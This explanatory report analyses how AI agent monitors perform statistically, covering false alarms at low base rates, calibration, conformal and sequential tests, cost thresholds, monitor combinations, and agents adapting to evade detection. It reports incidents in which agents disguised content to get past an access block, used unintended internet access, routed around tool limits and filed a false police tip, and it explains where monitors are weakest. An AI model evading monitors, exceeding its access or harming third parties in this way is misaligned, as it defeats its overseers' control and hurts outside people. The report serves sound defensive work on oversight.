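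About one alarm in 480 is real, a precision of 0.2%. With the same error rates and a base rate of 1%, precision was 67%. Even perfect recall, catching all 100 bad actions, would raise precision only to 0.25%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 120,000.

In 1999, the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection, using the example of a system that writes a million audit records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms, rather than the ability to recognise intrusions, limits a detector's usefulness.

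False alarms also add up within a single run. If each check of a good action has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in 200 checked actions is

1 − 0.996^200 ≈ 55%

In practice, false alarms cluster in fewer runs than they would if the checks were independent, because an agent that needs an unusual command often needs it several times.

At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the monitor is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But by the same arithmetic, false alarms alone would produce that share if the monitor checked about 26 actions in each session.

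### What does a score of 0.99 mean?

A monitor is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often actions are bad. For example, 80% of the actions it scores at 0.8 should be bad. To measure calibration, testers group labelled actions by score, then compare the average score in each group with the share that were bad. The table shows invented results for 1,000 actions.

| Score | Actions | Average score | Share that were bad | Gap |
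|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 800 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of actions in each group:

0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.04

The scores high enough to raise an alarm are wrong by 0.20, even though the average error is only 0.04. The rarer high scores are, the less their errors affect the average. Good calibration also doesn't make a monitor useful. A monitor that gives every action a score equal to the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but it gives a theft the same score as a repair.

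Rare misbehaviour makes calibration hard to test. A random sample of 10,000 of the company's actions would contain, on average, only 0.1 bad actions. Testers can instead label every high-scoring action and a random sample of the rest, then weight each label by the number of actions it stands for. If they read one in 1,000 of the low-scoring actions and find a single theft, it counts as about 1,000 thefts, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the sample happens to include that theft.

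A classifier that was well calibrated on its training data also needs a correction if bad cases are rarer in use. The correction works on odds:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of good and bad cases gives an action a score of 0.99, which means odds of 99 to 1 that the action is bad. If only one case in 10,000 is bad in deployment, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999. The corrected odds are 99 to 9,999, or a probability of about 1%. A score of 0.999 becomes about 9%, and one of 0.9999 becomes 50%.

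The differences that matter are therefore at the top of the scale, where many LLM judges' scores are too coarse to show them. The judge in *HARDE*, for example, gives whole-number scores from 0 to 100, so it can't give a score between 99 and 100. Its operator can still look up how often past actions that scored 100 were bad, but the scores can't rank those actions against one another.

The correction is valid only if the kinds of good and bad actions stay the same. It doesn't repair a classifier that was already badly calibrated, as some of the generative text classifiers in Kasa and colleagues' comparison were. The operator also needs the new base rate and can't infer it from the number of alarms. With no bad actions, the company's monitor would flag 0.4000% of its traffic, and with 100 bad actions it would flag 0.4008%. The uncertainty in the false-positive rate is far larger than that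 difference. Anthropic measured the rate on 10,000 calls, of which the monitor blocked about 40, which is consistent with a true rate from about 0.3% to 0.5%.

### How can a baseline limit its false alarms?

No correction for the base rate can turn a baseline's score into a probability of harm, because a baseline has no estimate of P(x|bad).

A baseline can still limit its false-positive rate with conformal p-values, which come from a method that the mathematician Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the late 1990s. The builders set aside n good runs that they did not use to fit the baseline, and score each one. For a new run, they calculate

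p = (1 + number of set-aside runs that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If three of 999 set-aside runs score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 4/1,000, or 0.004. Flagging every run with a p-value of 0.004 or less gives a false-positive rate of at most 0.4%. A new good run is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 runs, so it has a 0.4% chance of landing in the top four. This limit holds even if the baseline is a poor model of normal behaviour, but a poor model will catch fewer bad runs.

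If one run in 10,000 is bad, about 40 good runs in every 10,000 will have a p-value of 0.004 or lower, so a run flagged at that level is still very probably good. A p-value of 0.004 therefore doesn't mean that the run has a 0.4% chance of being good.

The method assumes that the new good runs and the set-aside runs are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. A new version of the agent breaks this assumption. If the new version adds trial deployments to 40% of repairs, as in the earlier example, the false-positive rate could rise to 40%, while the formula would still give 0.4%.

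The set-aside runs must also be free of bad behaviour. If four of the 999 contain unnoticed thefts and have the highest scores, a new theft with a lower score will never raise an alarm. This mistake lowers recall without adding false alarms, so the operator has little reason to suspect it.

Even when the assumptions hold, the 0.4% is an average over all the sets of runs the builders might have drawn. For any one set of 999, the true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.9%. The smallest possible p-value from a set of n is 1 / (n + 1), so very low rates need large sets. Half of the company's alarms would be real at a false-positive rate of one in 120,000, but to reach that rate its builders would need about 120,000 good actions that they had checked and set aside.

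### Checking one run many times

A runtime monitor may check the same run hundreds of times, so even if each check has a false-alarm limit of 0.4%, the chance of a false alarm somewhere in the run can exceed 0.4%. Dividing the 0.4% equally among 200 checks would limit each check to a one in 50,000 chance of a false alarm, which needs at least 49,999 set-aside examples.

Another method needs only 249 set-aside runs. It compares the new run's highest score so far with the highest score that each set-aside run reached at any point. An alarm at any step then counts towards the same 0.4%. The new runs have to be similar in length to the old ones, since a longer run has more chances to reach a high score.

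A monitor that also models bad behaviour can use a sequential test, a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It starts with a ratio of 1 and, after each step, multiplies it by

P(step | bad, earlier steps) / P(step | good, earlier steps)

The running product is the likelihood ratio for everything so far. Its average across good runs stays at 1, however long they last. The average can't exceed 1 even if the monitor stops each run when its ratio reaches 250, so at most one good run in 250 can ever reach that ratio. An alarm threshold of 250 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm at any point in a good run to 0.4%, however many times the monitor checks.

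Wald's test also has a lower threshold, at which it stops and accepts the innocent hypothesis. A runtime monitor should leave this threshold out, because an agent that has behaved well for 50 steps may still read a planted instruction at step 51.

Good behaviour early in the run can also hide a later theft. In the invented figures for the credentials file, opening it with a working token has a likelihood ratio of 500, enough to raise an alarm at once. If the agent first takes ten ordinary steps, each with a ratio of 0.9 because it is slightly less common among thieves, the running product falls to 0.35, and opening the file then raises it only to 174.

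In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed fixing this by resetting the running product to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Opening the credentials file then raises an alarm at any point in the run, but the guarantee about false alarms is weaker. With a threshold of 250, an agent doing good work will take at least 250 steps on average before the first false alarm, which is no better than a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action. Guaranteeing an average of 100,000 steps would require a threshold of 100,000, which opening the file would not reach without further evidence.

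These guarantees require an accurate model of good behaviour. If the model underestimates the probability of every ordinary step by 5%, that error alone multiplies the ratio by about 28,500 over 200 steps.

A classifier can run the same test without modelling the steps. If it was trained on equal numbers of good and bad runs and its probabilities are right at every stage of a run, its odds equal the running likelihood ratio, so a threshold of 250 corresponds to a score of 0.996. Real classifiers only approximate this, so their builders should check the threshold against the highest score reached in each of a set of complete good runs.

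### What threshold do the costs imply?

Whether 480 alarms for one real case is too many depends on what the alarms cost and what they prevent. If an action is bad with probability p, an alarm costs (1 − p) × C(false alarm) on average, and no alarm costs p × C(miss). The alarm is the cheaper choice when

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

Suppose dismissing a false alarm takes $5 of a person's time, and a missed bad action costs $50,000. Reviewing an alarm is then worthwhile if the chance that it is real exceeds 5 / 50,005, or about one in 10,000. One in 480 of the company's alarms is real, which is well above that threshold. Dismissing the false ones costs $200,000 a day, and catching the real ones would prevent $4.15 million in daily losses if the reviewers recognised every real case.

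The same rule can be written as a threshold on the likelihood ratio:

L(x) > (C(false alarm) / C(miss)) × (P(good) / P(bad))

If one action in 100,000 is bad, the right side is 0.0001 × 99,999, or about 10. For a classifier trained on balanced data, that means a score threshold of 0.91. The rarity of bad actions raises the threshold, while the great harm from missing one lowers it.

A monitor's alarms can be worth their cost on average even when some of them are not. If the company used only the fast first stage of Claude Code's classifier, it would catch about 10 more bad actions a day, preventing $520,000 of harm, but reviewers would have to read about 810,000 more false alarms, at a cost of $4.05 million. These extra alarms would cost more than the harm they prevent, even though the fast stage's alarms as a whole would still be worth their cost.

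The calculation changes if nobody has to read the alarms. Claude Code lets a blocked agent try another way, so a false alarm usually causes only one retry, according to Anthropic. If a retry costs 5 cents, the threshold falls to about one in a million. The 810,000 extra false alarms then cost about $40,000 a day, and the fast stage alone looks like the better choice.

That conclusion holds only while blocks are few enough for the agent to keep working. At a false-positive rate of 8.5%, a session with 200 checked actions would have about 17 wrong blocks, close to the 20 at which Claude Code returns to manual approval. The 5-cent figure also excludes the loss when the agent gives up on a legitimate approach or settles for a worse one.

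Other responses make a false alarm more expensive. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors agents in testing environments for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. If ending a long test by mistake costs $500 and a miss still costs $50,000, the threshold rises to about 1%. An escape that damages another company's systems could cost far more than $50,000, which would lower the threshold again.

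The harm from a miss depends on the action. In a study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic graded harm from 0, for fully reversible actions such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for actions like leaking a company's entire source code. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7. A $5 review is justified by a 0.02% chance of a $500,000 loss, where the expected loss is $100, but not by a 10% chance of losing a scratch file worth $1, where it is 10 cents.

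### How much can 52 bad actions show?

All of these sums used a recall of 83%, which rests on about nine misses in 52 overeager actions. The Wilson interval gives the range of true miss rates consistent with such a count:

( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 9/52 and n = 52, the interval runs from 9.4% to 29.7%. On a day with 100 bad actions, the company could expect to lose between about $470,000 and $1.5 million through misses. Narrowing the interval to about five points on either side would take about 220 bad actions. If one action in 100,000 is bad, collecting that many would mean finding every bad action among about 22 million.

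The interval accounts only for sampling error. Anthropic explains that the 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The test set therefore excludes bad actions that nobody noticed, and the monitor may well miss a larger share of those.

If a test finds no failures in n independent tries, the true failure rate could plausibly still be as high as about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. If the true rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − q)^n, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n.

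The testing company Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code on 72 scenarios in which hidden text tried to take control of the agent, running each scenario ten times. With the monitor switched on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. If all 720 were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.4%. But runs of the same scenario may tend to end the same way. If they always did, the test would amount to only 72 attempts, and the limit would be about 4%.

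The result is also weak evidence that the monitor works. Without the monitor, an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, which is less than one success in 720 attempts. Zero successes would therefore have been unsurprising even if the monitor did nothing.

### A thousand alerts and none at the top

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents has processed far more runs, with tens of millions of trajectories in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, according to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. Many of these were deliberate tests of the monitor by staff. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

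If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the monitor raised a moderate alert for at most one trajectory in 20,000. Even if every alert was false, the false-positive rate at that level was no more than 0.005%. There were about seven alerts a day, few enough for people to investigate each one.

So few alerts could mean that misbehaviour is rare, that the monitor misses most of it, or both. OpenAI concedes in its disclosure that it cannot yet measure the miss rate on real traffic with confidence. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and found others. That is encouraging, but the cases employees notice are probably the conspicuous ones.

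The absence of top-level alerts is ambiguous in the same way. If the monitor catches only one case of scheming in ten, it has about a 4% chance of flagging none of 30 cases, so as many as 30 could plausibly have occurred. With perfect recall, even one case would have produced an alert. The monitor also didn't cover less than 0.1% of the traffic, mostly from unusual or local set-ups, which could amount to almost 20,000 of the 20 million trajectories.

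An alert can be worth more than the incident behind it. In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and then tried to disguise suspicious content and build it in pieces so that no single step looked wrong. Investigators found that the wording of the developer's instructions had encouraged this. After OpenAI changed the wording, similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. The calculations for the imaginary company leave out this benefit because they count only the loss from the flagged action.

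Anthropic had to search for even rarer events in 2026, after Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A configuration error had left the models with internet access they weren't supposed to have. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for Claude to review. The search found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about.

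The first scan reduced the number of transcripts by a factor of about 52, yet only one in 2.3 million of those it passed on led to a serious case, counting one transcript per incident. If the second stage had wrongly flagged 0.4% of the transcripts it received, people would have had to read about 37,000 to find the four serious cases.

It is reassuring that the search found all four known incidents, but four is a small sample. A search with a true recall of only 47% would still find all four about 5% of the time. An earlier search missed one of them. Before announcing the first three incidents in July, Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts that it believed might involve internet access. Its method for choosing them overlooked a group that also had access, and the fourth incident, from January, was in that group.

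### How well do people do the same job?

The usual alternative to a monitor is to ask the user for permission. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a specially built environment. They knew researchers were evaluating them, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran.

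The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Of the 116 commands the classifier missed, the testers stopped six, or about 5%.

People appear to have done so badly partly because dangerous commands were rare. Early in a session, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they stopped about 5%, while the classifier's rate did not change. Outside the study, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of requests to run a command. They may pay more attention to plans, though plans may also be wrong more often.

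Suppose the company's alarm reviewers did no better than these testers. If they recognised 13.6% of the 83 real cases a day, they would prevent about $560,000 of losses for $200,000 of reviewing. At 5%, they would prevent about $208,000 and barely cover the cost. People who investigate alarms full-time would probably do better than programmers interrupted by a prompt. But they would still have to read about 480 alarms for each real one, so their attention could fade in the same way.

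With 1,053 trials, chance could move the classifier's 89% by only about two percentage points, unless the researchers used the same few commands many times. It is less certain how well the result applies outside the study. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas Claude Code's monitor is least reliable when it is unclear whether the user authorised an action. The testers might also have been more careful if they had been working on their own code. Catch rates don't measure false alarms, so a monitor that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

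Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor. The base rate complicates this comparison too, because both figures are shares of flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions among those with the monitor, the share with serious harm would be lower even if the monitor prevented nothing. Users also chose the mode themselves, and may have chosen differently for risky work.

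### Alarms that come too late

An alarm can only prevent damage that hasn't happened yet. If a late alarm saves only a tenth of the $50,000, a $5 review is worth its cost to the company when the chance of bad behaviour is above one in 1,000, rather than one in 10,000. OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reviews a session only after it ends, so it can limit the consequences of an action and prevent a repetition, but it can't stop the action.

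In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed an incident that took much longer to find. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

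The direct damage was small because the police website had marked the tip as spam and nobody had investigated it. The police still called the delay unacceptable and pointed out that such cases involve real victims and grieving families. For more than two months, no alarm about the incident prompted Anthropic to shut down the automated testing process, which it did only after discovering the tip.

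This case would also have been difficult for a baseline. The model's task was to use random websites, which ordinarily involves filling in forms. Filling in this form was harmful because of the website's purpose and because the information was false, but neither necessarily makes the action improbable.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) places the false tip in one of four categories. In the other three, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its web tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. Some involved US government agency websites, so the company had to notify each agency and brief the White House.

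Because the behaviour was discovered late, Anthropic also turned off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it could confirm that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch such behaviour. If "reliably" means missing fewer than 1% of these actions, then by the rule of three, confirming it would require about 300 independent test cases with no misses.

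## What happens when the agent adapts, and does combining monitors help?

The result of a test with 300 cases and no misses applies to future cases only if they resemble the 300. Future cases may differ if the agent's bad behaviour changes in response to the monitor. Most of the evidence on such changes comes from image classifiers, and only a few defensive tests involve agents.

Suppose a monitor's recall of 83% is an average over three kinds of bad run, and the developers use its alarms to retrain the agent. Each kind then becomes rarer in proportion to how often the monitor catches it.

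| Kind of bad run | Share of bad runs | Recall | Share after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 95% | 18% |
| B | 30% | 80% | 35% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 47% |

Average recall falls to 54%, although the monitor is the same and no agent intended to avoid it. If the retraining removed bad behaviour, the number of bad runs falls from 100 to 17, and the monitor misses about eight of those, whereas it missed 17 of the original 100. If the retraining only changed the form of the behaviour, there are still 100 bad runs and the monitor misses about 46. An agent that knew the monitor's weakest point could move straight to kind C, and recall would be 20%.

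When a monitor works well, dishonest agents may adapt to it, so its measured recall can go out of date. Its measured false-positive rate stays valid until the work that honest agents do changes, because those agents have no reason to respond to the monitor.

Adaptation also changes which monitor is best. The likelihood-ratio rule gives the highest recall when P(x|bad), the distribution of bad runs, is fixed, so it favours the common kinds of bad run. A monitor with 70% recall on every kind would have lower recall than the likelihood-ratio rule in an ordinary test (70% against 83%), but higher recall after the retraining.

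A classifier is likely to be weakest where it has few training examples. If one kind of misbehavior makes up a tenth of bad runs, a training set with 52 bad runs contains about five examples of it. A baseline of good conduct is weakest where bad conduct resembles good conduct. A monitor that models both good and bad runs can include a guess about how misbehaving agents will respond to it, but this helps only if the guess is right.

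### Does looking normal limit the harm?

To escape a baseline, an agent has to behave roughly as honest agents do, which could restrict the damage it does. Let P(x) be the probability that an honest agent produces the run x, and Q(x) the probability that the misbehaving agent does. If Q(x) is never more than k times P(x), then adding up all the runs that contain some harmful outcome gives

Q(harm) ≤ k × P(harm)

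If the outcome occurs in one honest run in 100,000 and k is 10, the misbehaving agent can cause it in at most one run in 10,000.

In practice the limit can be much looser. Honest runs vary, so a monitor must allow some excess surprisal, and a tolerance of 6 nats per run corresponds to a k of about 400. The limit is then one run in 250, or 40 a day at a company that does 10,000 repairs a day. A baseline also scores runs one at a time instead of comparing Q with P directly. The agent that never runs its tests had the most probable run, even though almost no honest agent skips them every time.

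The limit covers only what the monitor's record contains, so it would not have covered Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, which looked like ordinary form-filling. The limit also helps little if an agent's ordinary work already lets it do great damage.

Operators can tighten the limit by reducing what honest agents need to do. If a separate service handles logins, an honest agent making a repair never has to open the credentials file, even when a token has expired. Opening the file is then suspicious in every run.

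### Image classifiers under attack

In image classification, an adversarial example is a picture altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. According to one theory, such pictures lie far from natural pictures of any class. If so, a generative classifier should resist them, because an altered picture of a cat would be improbable as a picture of a dog.

In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018) compared generative and discriminative classifiers on handwritten digits and on photographs of aeroplanes and frogs. The generative classifiers generally kept more of their accuracy against alterations of the same size. When one type of attack fooled the generative digit classifiers, the altered digits had often become ambiguous to people too. For example, a digit altered to pass as a 3 had come to look partly like a 3. Someone building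 a monitor would hope for a similar result, where an agent trying to look normal has to behave more normally.

However, the generative classifiers were still vulnerable to attack. When an attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, it reduced all four generative digit classifiers to below 10% accuracy. On the photographs, changes of up to 0.1 reduced accuracy to between 14% and 38%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma also tested a detector that rejected pictures with a low likelihood, using a threshold that flagged 5% of clean training images. It caught heavily altered digits but missed visibly altered photographs. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector lowered the detection rate, but it also fooled the classifier less often.

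Later work combined the two approaches. In *Your Classifier Can Do More*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of training a classifier on the CIFAR-10 photographs. A hybrid model here is one network trained both to predict the label and to model the image. Adversarial training adds altered images, with their correct labels, to the training data.

| Training | Accuracy under attack |
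|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 0.06% |
| Original hybrid | 7.28% |
| Later hybrid | 43.64% |
| Adversarial training | 55.08% |
| Hybrid with adversarial training | 66.12% |

Modelling the images helped, but training on attacks helped more, and the combination did best. In the standard classifier, altered images scored worse than the originals by an average of 10.18 on the model's own scale, compared with 0.89 in the combined model. This smaller gap makes the classifier robust, but it may also make altered images harder to detect with a monitor that uses the same model to flag low-likelihood inputs.

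Some of the reported robustness may come from weak tests. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), a paper on defending image classifiers, cites several studies in which a standard set of attacks made diffusion models look more robust than they were. The attacks missed weaknesses because they could not get accurate information from the models.

The kind of generative model also matters. In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) built a classifier that turns an image into tokens and predicts them in sequence, much as a language model does with text. It came within one percentage point of a diffusion classifier's accuracy on 100 classes of photograph, with 89 times less computation. But it did not match the robustness to changed conditions that researchers had reported for diffusion classifiers. Its likelihoods were also unstable, because noise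 almost invisible in the picture changed 69% of the tokens. Averaging the likelihood over several noisy copies improved accuracy. Li and colleagues note in their work on shortcuts that adversarial robustness has not carried over to distribution shift, so a classifier that resists attacks may still fail when conditions change.

### How much carries over to agents?

Image attacks are easy to study because they must change the image only slightly, which keeps the true label the same. An agent, by contrast, can take a completely different series of actions, and even a small difference, such as one word in the user's request, can turn a permitted action into a forbidden one. Bad runs may also closely resemble good ones, because most of their steps can be ordinary.

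Spam filtering is a closer precedent, because it involves text written by people who adapt to the filter. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma note that naive Bayes, a standard spam filter, is known to be fragile. They also cite work from 2004 that made generative classifiers more secure by including the attacker's strategy in the model. The image results are therefore a reason to test generative monitors against adapting agents, but not to assume the monitors would do well.

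A generative monitor may be easier to update after an incident. Chen and colleagues could add new classes to their generative classifier without going back to the old training data, because it models each class separately. A discriminative classifier tends to forget old classes when it learns new ones. Similarly, developers could add a model of a newly discovered kind of misbehaviour to a generative monitor without changing its other models, though they would still need examples of that misbehaviour.

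### What defensive tests on agents found

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing Claude Code's monitor by inserting synthetic attacks into real records of coding work. The attacks covered broad failures, data leaks and safety-related threats. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then retested the monitor with attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

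Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the held-out set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of the held-out attacks, it would have missed 120 out of 1,000. The new version would catch about 60 of those and miss about 18 of the other 880, for a miss rate of about 7.8%. The improvement therefore extended to attacks the engineers had not studied.

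This is good evidence that the monitor learned something general, but it does not measure adaptation, because the held-out set is fixed and an adapting opponent would study the new version to find what it still misses. Anthropic also warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The announcement gives no false-positive rate for the stronger version, so some of the gain could have come from blocking more actions overall, including harmless ones.

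Trajectory Labs' tests, which used hidden text to try to take control of the agent, had a similar limit. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models it reported on, so none was tailored to the models under test. When the agent had full access, 19.03% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 5.83% when it ran with Auto-review. Some of that difference may come from Codex's sandbox rather than the monitor, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the tests.

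Monitoring is also becoming harder for reasons that have little to do with any one monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) expected. Their evidence comes from the institute's tests of frontier models before release. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) also expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

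Both kinds of monitor lose evidence if a model's reasoning becomes less informative. A monitor that reads only actions and user messages, as Claude Code's does, depends less on that evidence, but it also can't use the reasoning when it is informative. The change can also make test results out of date, since recall measured on last year's agent may overstate recall on this year's. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effects and limits as poorly understood.

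### Either alarm or both?

If every monitor misses some bad actions, adding a second that misses different ones should help. Suppose one monitor misses 17% of bad actions and another misses 30%, and each wrongly flags 0.4% of good actions. The operator can act when either monitor flags an action, or only when both do. Under either rule, the combined error rates depend on how often the two monitors are wrong about the same actions.

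| Rule | Bad actions missed, errors independent | Bad actions missed, errors overlap fully | Good actions flagged, errors independent | Good actions flagged, errors overlap fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either alarm | 5.1% | 17% | 0.80% | 0.40% |
| Both alarms | 41.9% | 30% | 0.0016% | 0.40% |

The 5.1% is 0.17 × 0.30. Real errors will probably overlap to some extent, because some actions are hard for any monitor to judge. Suppose half of the bad actions are easy and half are hard. The first monitor misses 4% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, and the second misses 10% and 50%. Their overall miss rates are still 17% and 30%. Even if their errors are independent within each half, together they miss

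(0.04 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.50) / 2 = 7.7%

Adaptation then increases the overlap between what the two monitors miss. Of the bad actions that escape both monitors, 97% are hard ones. If retraining made the easy and hard halves each rarer in proportion to how often at least one monitor caught them, the pair's miss rate would rise to 14.6%. So two monitors that complement each other well in a test may do so less well a few months later.

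At the imaginary company with 10 million actions a day, 100 of them bad, the first monitor alone catches 83 bad actions and raises 40,000 false alarms. If the two monitors' errors are independent, the either-alarm rule catches about 95 and raises 80,000 false alarms, while the both-alarms rule catches 58 and raises only 160. At $5 per false alarm and $50,000 per miss, the either-alarm rule adds about $200,000 a day in false alarms, so it is worthwhile if the second monitor catches at least four bad actions a day that the first missed. The both-alarms rule misses 25 more bad actions than the first monitor alone, which costs $1.25 million, and saves about $200,000 in reviewing. It makes more sense for a response that is disruptive when wrong, such as ending a long job.

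Both rules discard information by reducing each score to yes or no before combining the two. If the monitors' evidence is independent among good actions and among bad ones, the operator can multiply their likelihood ratios instead. Ratios of 40 and 0.2 give 8, which still favours the action being bad, but less strongly than 40 alone. If the evidence overlaps, the product counts some of it twice, as naive Bayes does. Logistic regression on the two scores can correct for this and has only three parameters to fit, but it needs labelled bad actions that both monitors have scored.

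The most useful monitor to add to an existing one is therefore one that fails on different cases, even if it is weaker overall. A baseline and a classifier are a promising combination because they tend to miss different cases. Lyons Keenan and colleagues recommend functional attribution for a similar reason, since it provides a signal that does not depend on activations. The overlap between a baseline's errors and a classifier's on the same agent runs still needs to be measured.

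Monitors can also differ in what they read. In Claude Code, a separate probe scans web pages, files and tool outputs for attempts to hijack the agent. If the probe finds something suspicious, the system adds a warning to the agent's context before the agent receives the content. The probe therefore checks content that the main monitor never receives.

### What does a first filter lose for good?

Running two monitors on every session can take too much computation, so many systems run a lightweight monitor first and send only the sessions it flags to a more demanding one. If the system acts only when the second monitor also raises an alarm, this gives the same verdicts as the both-alarms rule with less computation. If the first monitor flags 2% of sessions, the second does a fiftieth of the work it would do running on every session.

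Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a system of this kind with three layers. The first uses light statistical and machine-learning detectors to find outliers in an agent's logs and filter out most of the ordinary traffic. The second, a reasoning stage, gives a verdict on each flagged session and explains it in plain language. The third examines individual tool calls, their parameters and their history within the session. In this report's terms, the first layer resembles a baseline and the second resembles an LLM judge.

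Running the baseline first and the judge second suits both methods. A baseline takes little compute but tends to flag unusual, innocent work, which a judge can clear by considering what the agent was doing. But, as in Claude Code, the second stage can't recover what the first one let through. If the baseline catches 80% of bad sessions, the system's recall can't exceed 80%, however good the judge is. If the judge then recognises 90% of the bad sessions it receives, the system catches 72% overall. The sessions the baseline misses are those in which bad conduct looks statistically ordinary.

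An operator can find out what the filter misses by sending a random sample of unflagged sessions to the judge. This is slow when bad sessions are rare. If the filter misses 20 a day and the operator samples 1% of the unflagged traffic, the sample will contain about one missed session every five days. Lowering the filter's threshold catches more bad sessions but also sends more sessions to the judge. For the most harmful actions, such as deleting a live database, it may be worth sending every case straight to the judge.

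Google Cloud's system runs alongside the agent, so it adds no delay but raises the alarm only after the agent has acted. It covers misuse of tools, abuse of access rights, failures that spread between agents, agents that abandon their role, and excessive use of resources. The overview gives no error rates for the layers, so it is unknown how much the first layer misses.

### Training one model to do both jobs

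Like Trajectory Guard, the hybrid image models combine the two approaches during training. They use both parts of the earlier split of log P(x, y): log P(y|x), which is the classifier's goal, and log P(x), which is the baseline's. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained image models to maximise

α × r × log P(x) + (1 − α) × log P(y|x)

where α sets the mixture, from 0 for a pure classifier to 1 for a pure model of the images. The factor r keeps the two parts at a similar strength, since otherwise one could swamp the other.

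One network can do both jobs because a classifier's raw scores contain more information than its verdict uses. Suppose a monitor gives one run a score of 5 for good and 1 for bad, and another run −3 and −7. The difference is 4 both times, so the probability of bad is 1.8% for both. The hybrid also treats the total

log( e^(score for good) + e^(score for bad) )

as the log-probability of the run, up to a constant. The totals are 5.02 and −2.98, so the second run is about 3,000 times less probable than the first. An ordinary classifier would pass both runs with equal confidence, while a hybrid could pass the first and flag the second as unfamiliar.

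Chang Ortega and colleagues compared their models with human vision on six benchmarks, including judgements of similarity, uncertainty about ambiguous images and errors on distorted ones. The best match always came from a mixture, often with α near 0.5. The benchmarks measured resemblance to people, so we can't tell from them which mixture would catch the most misconduct.

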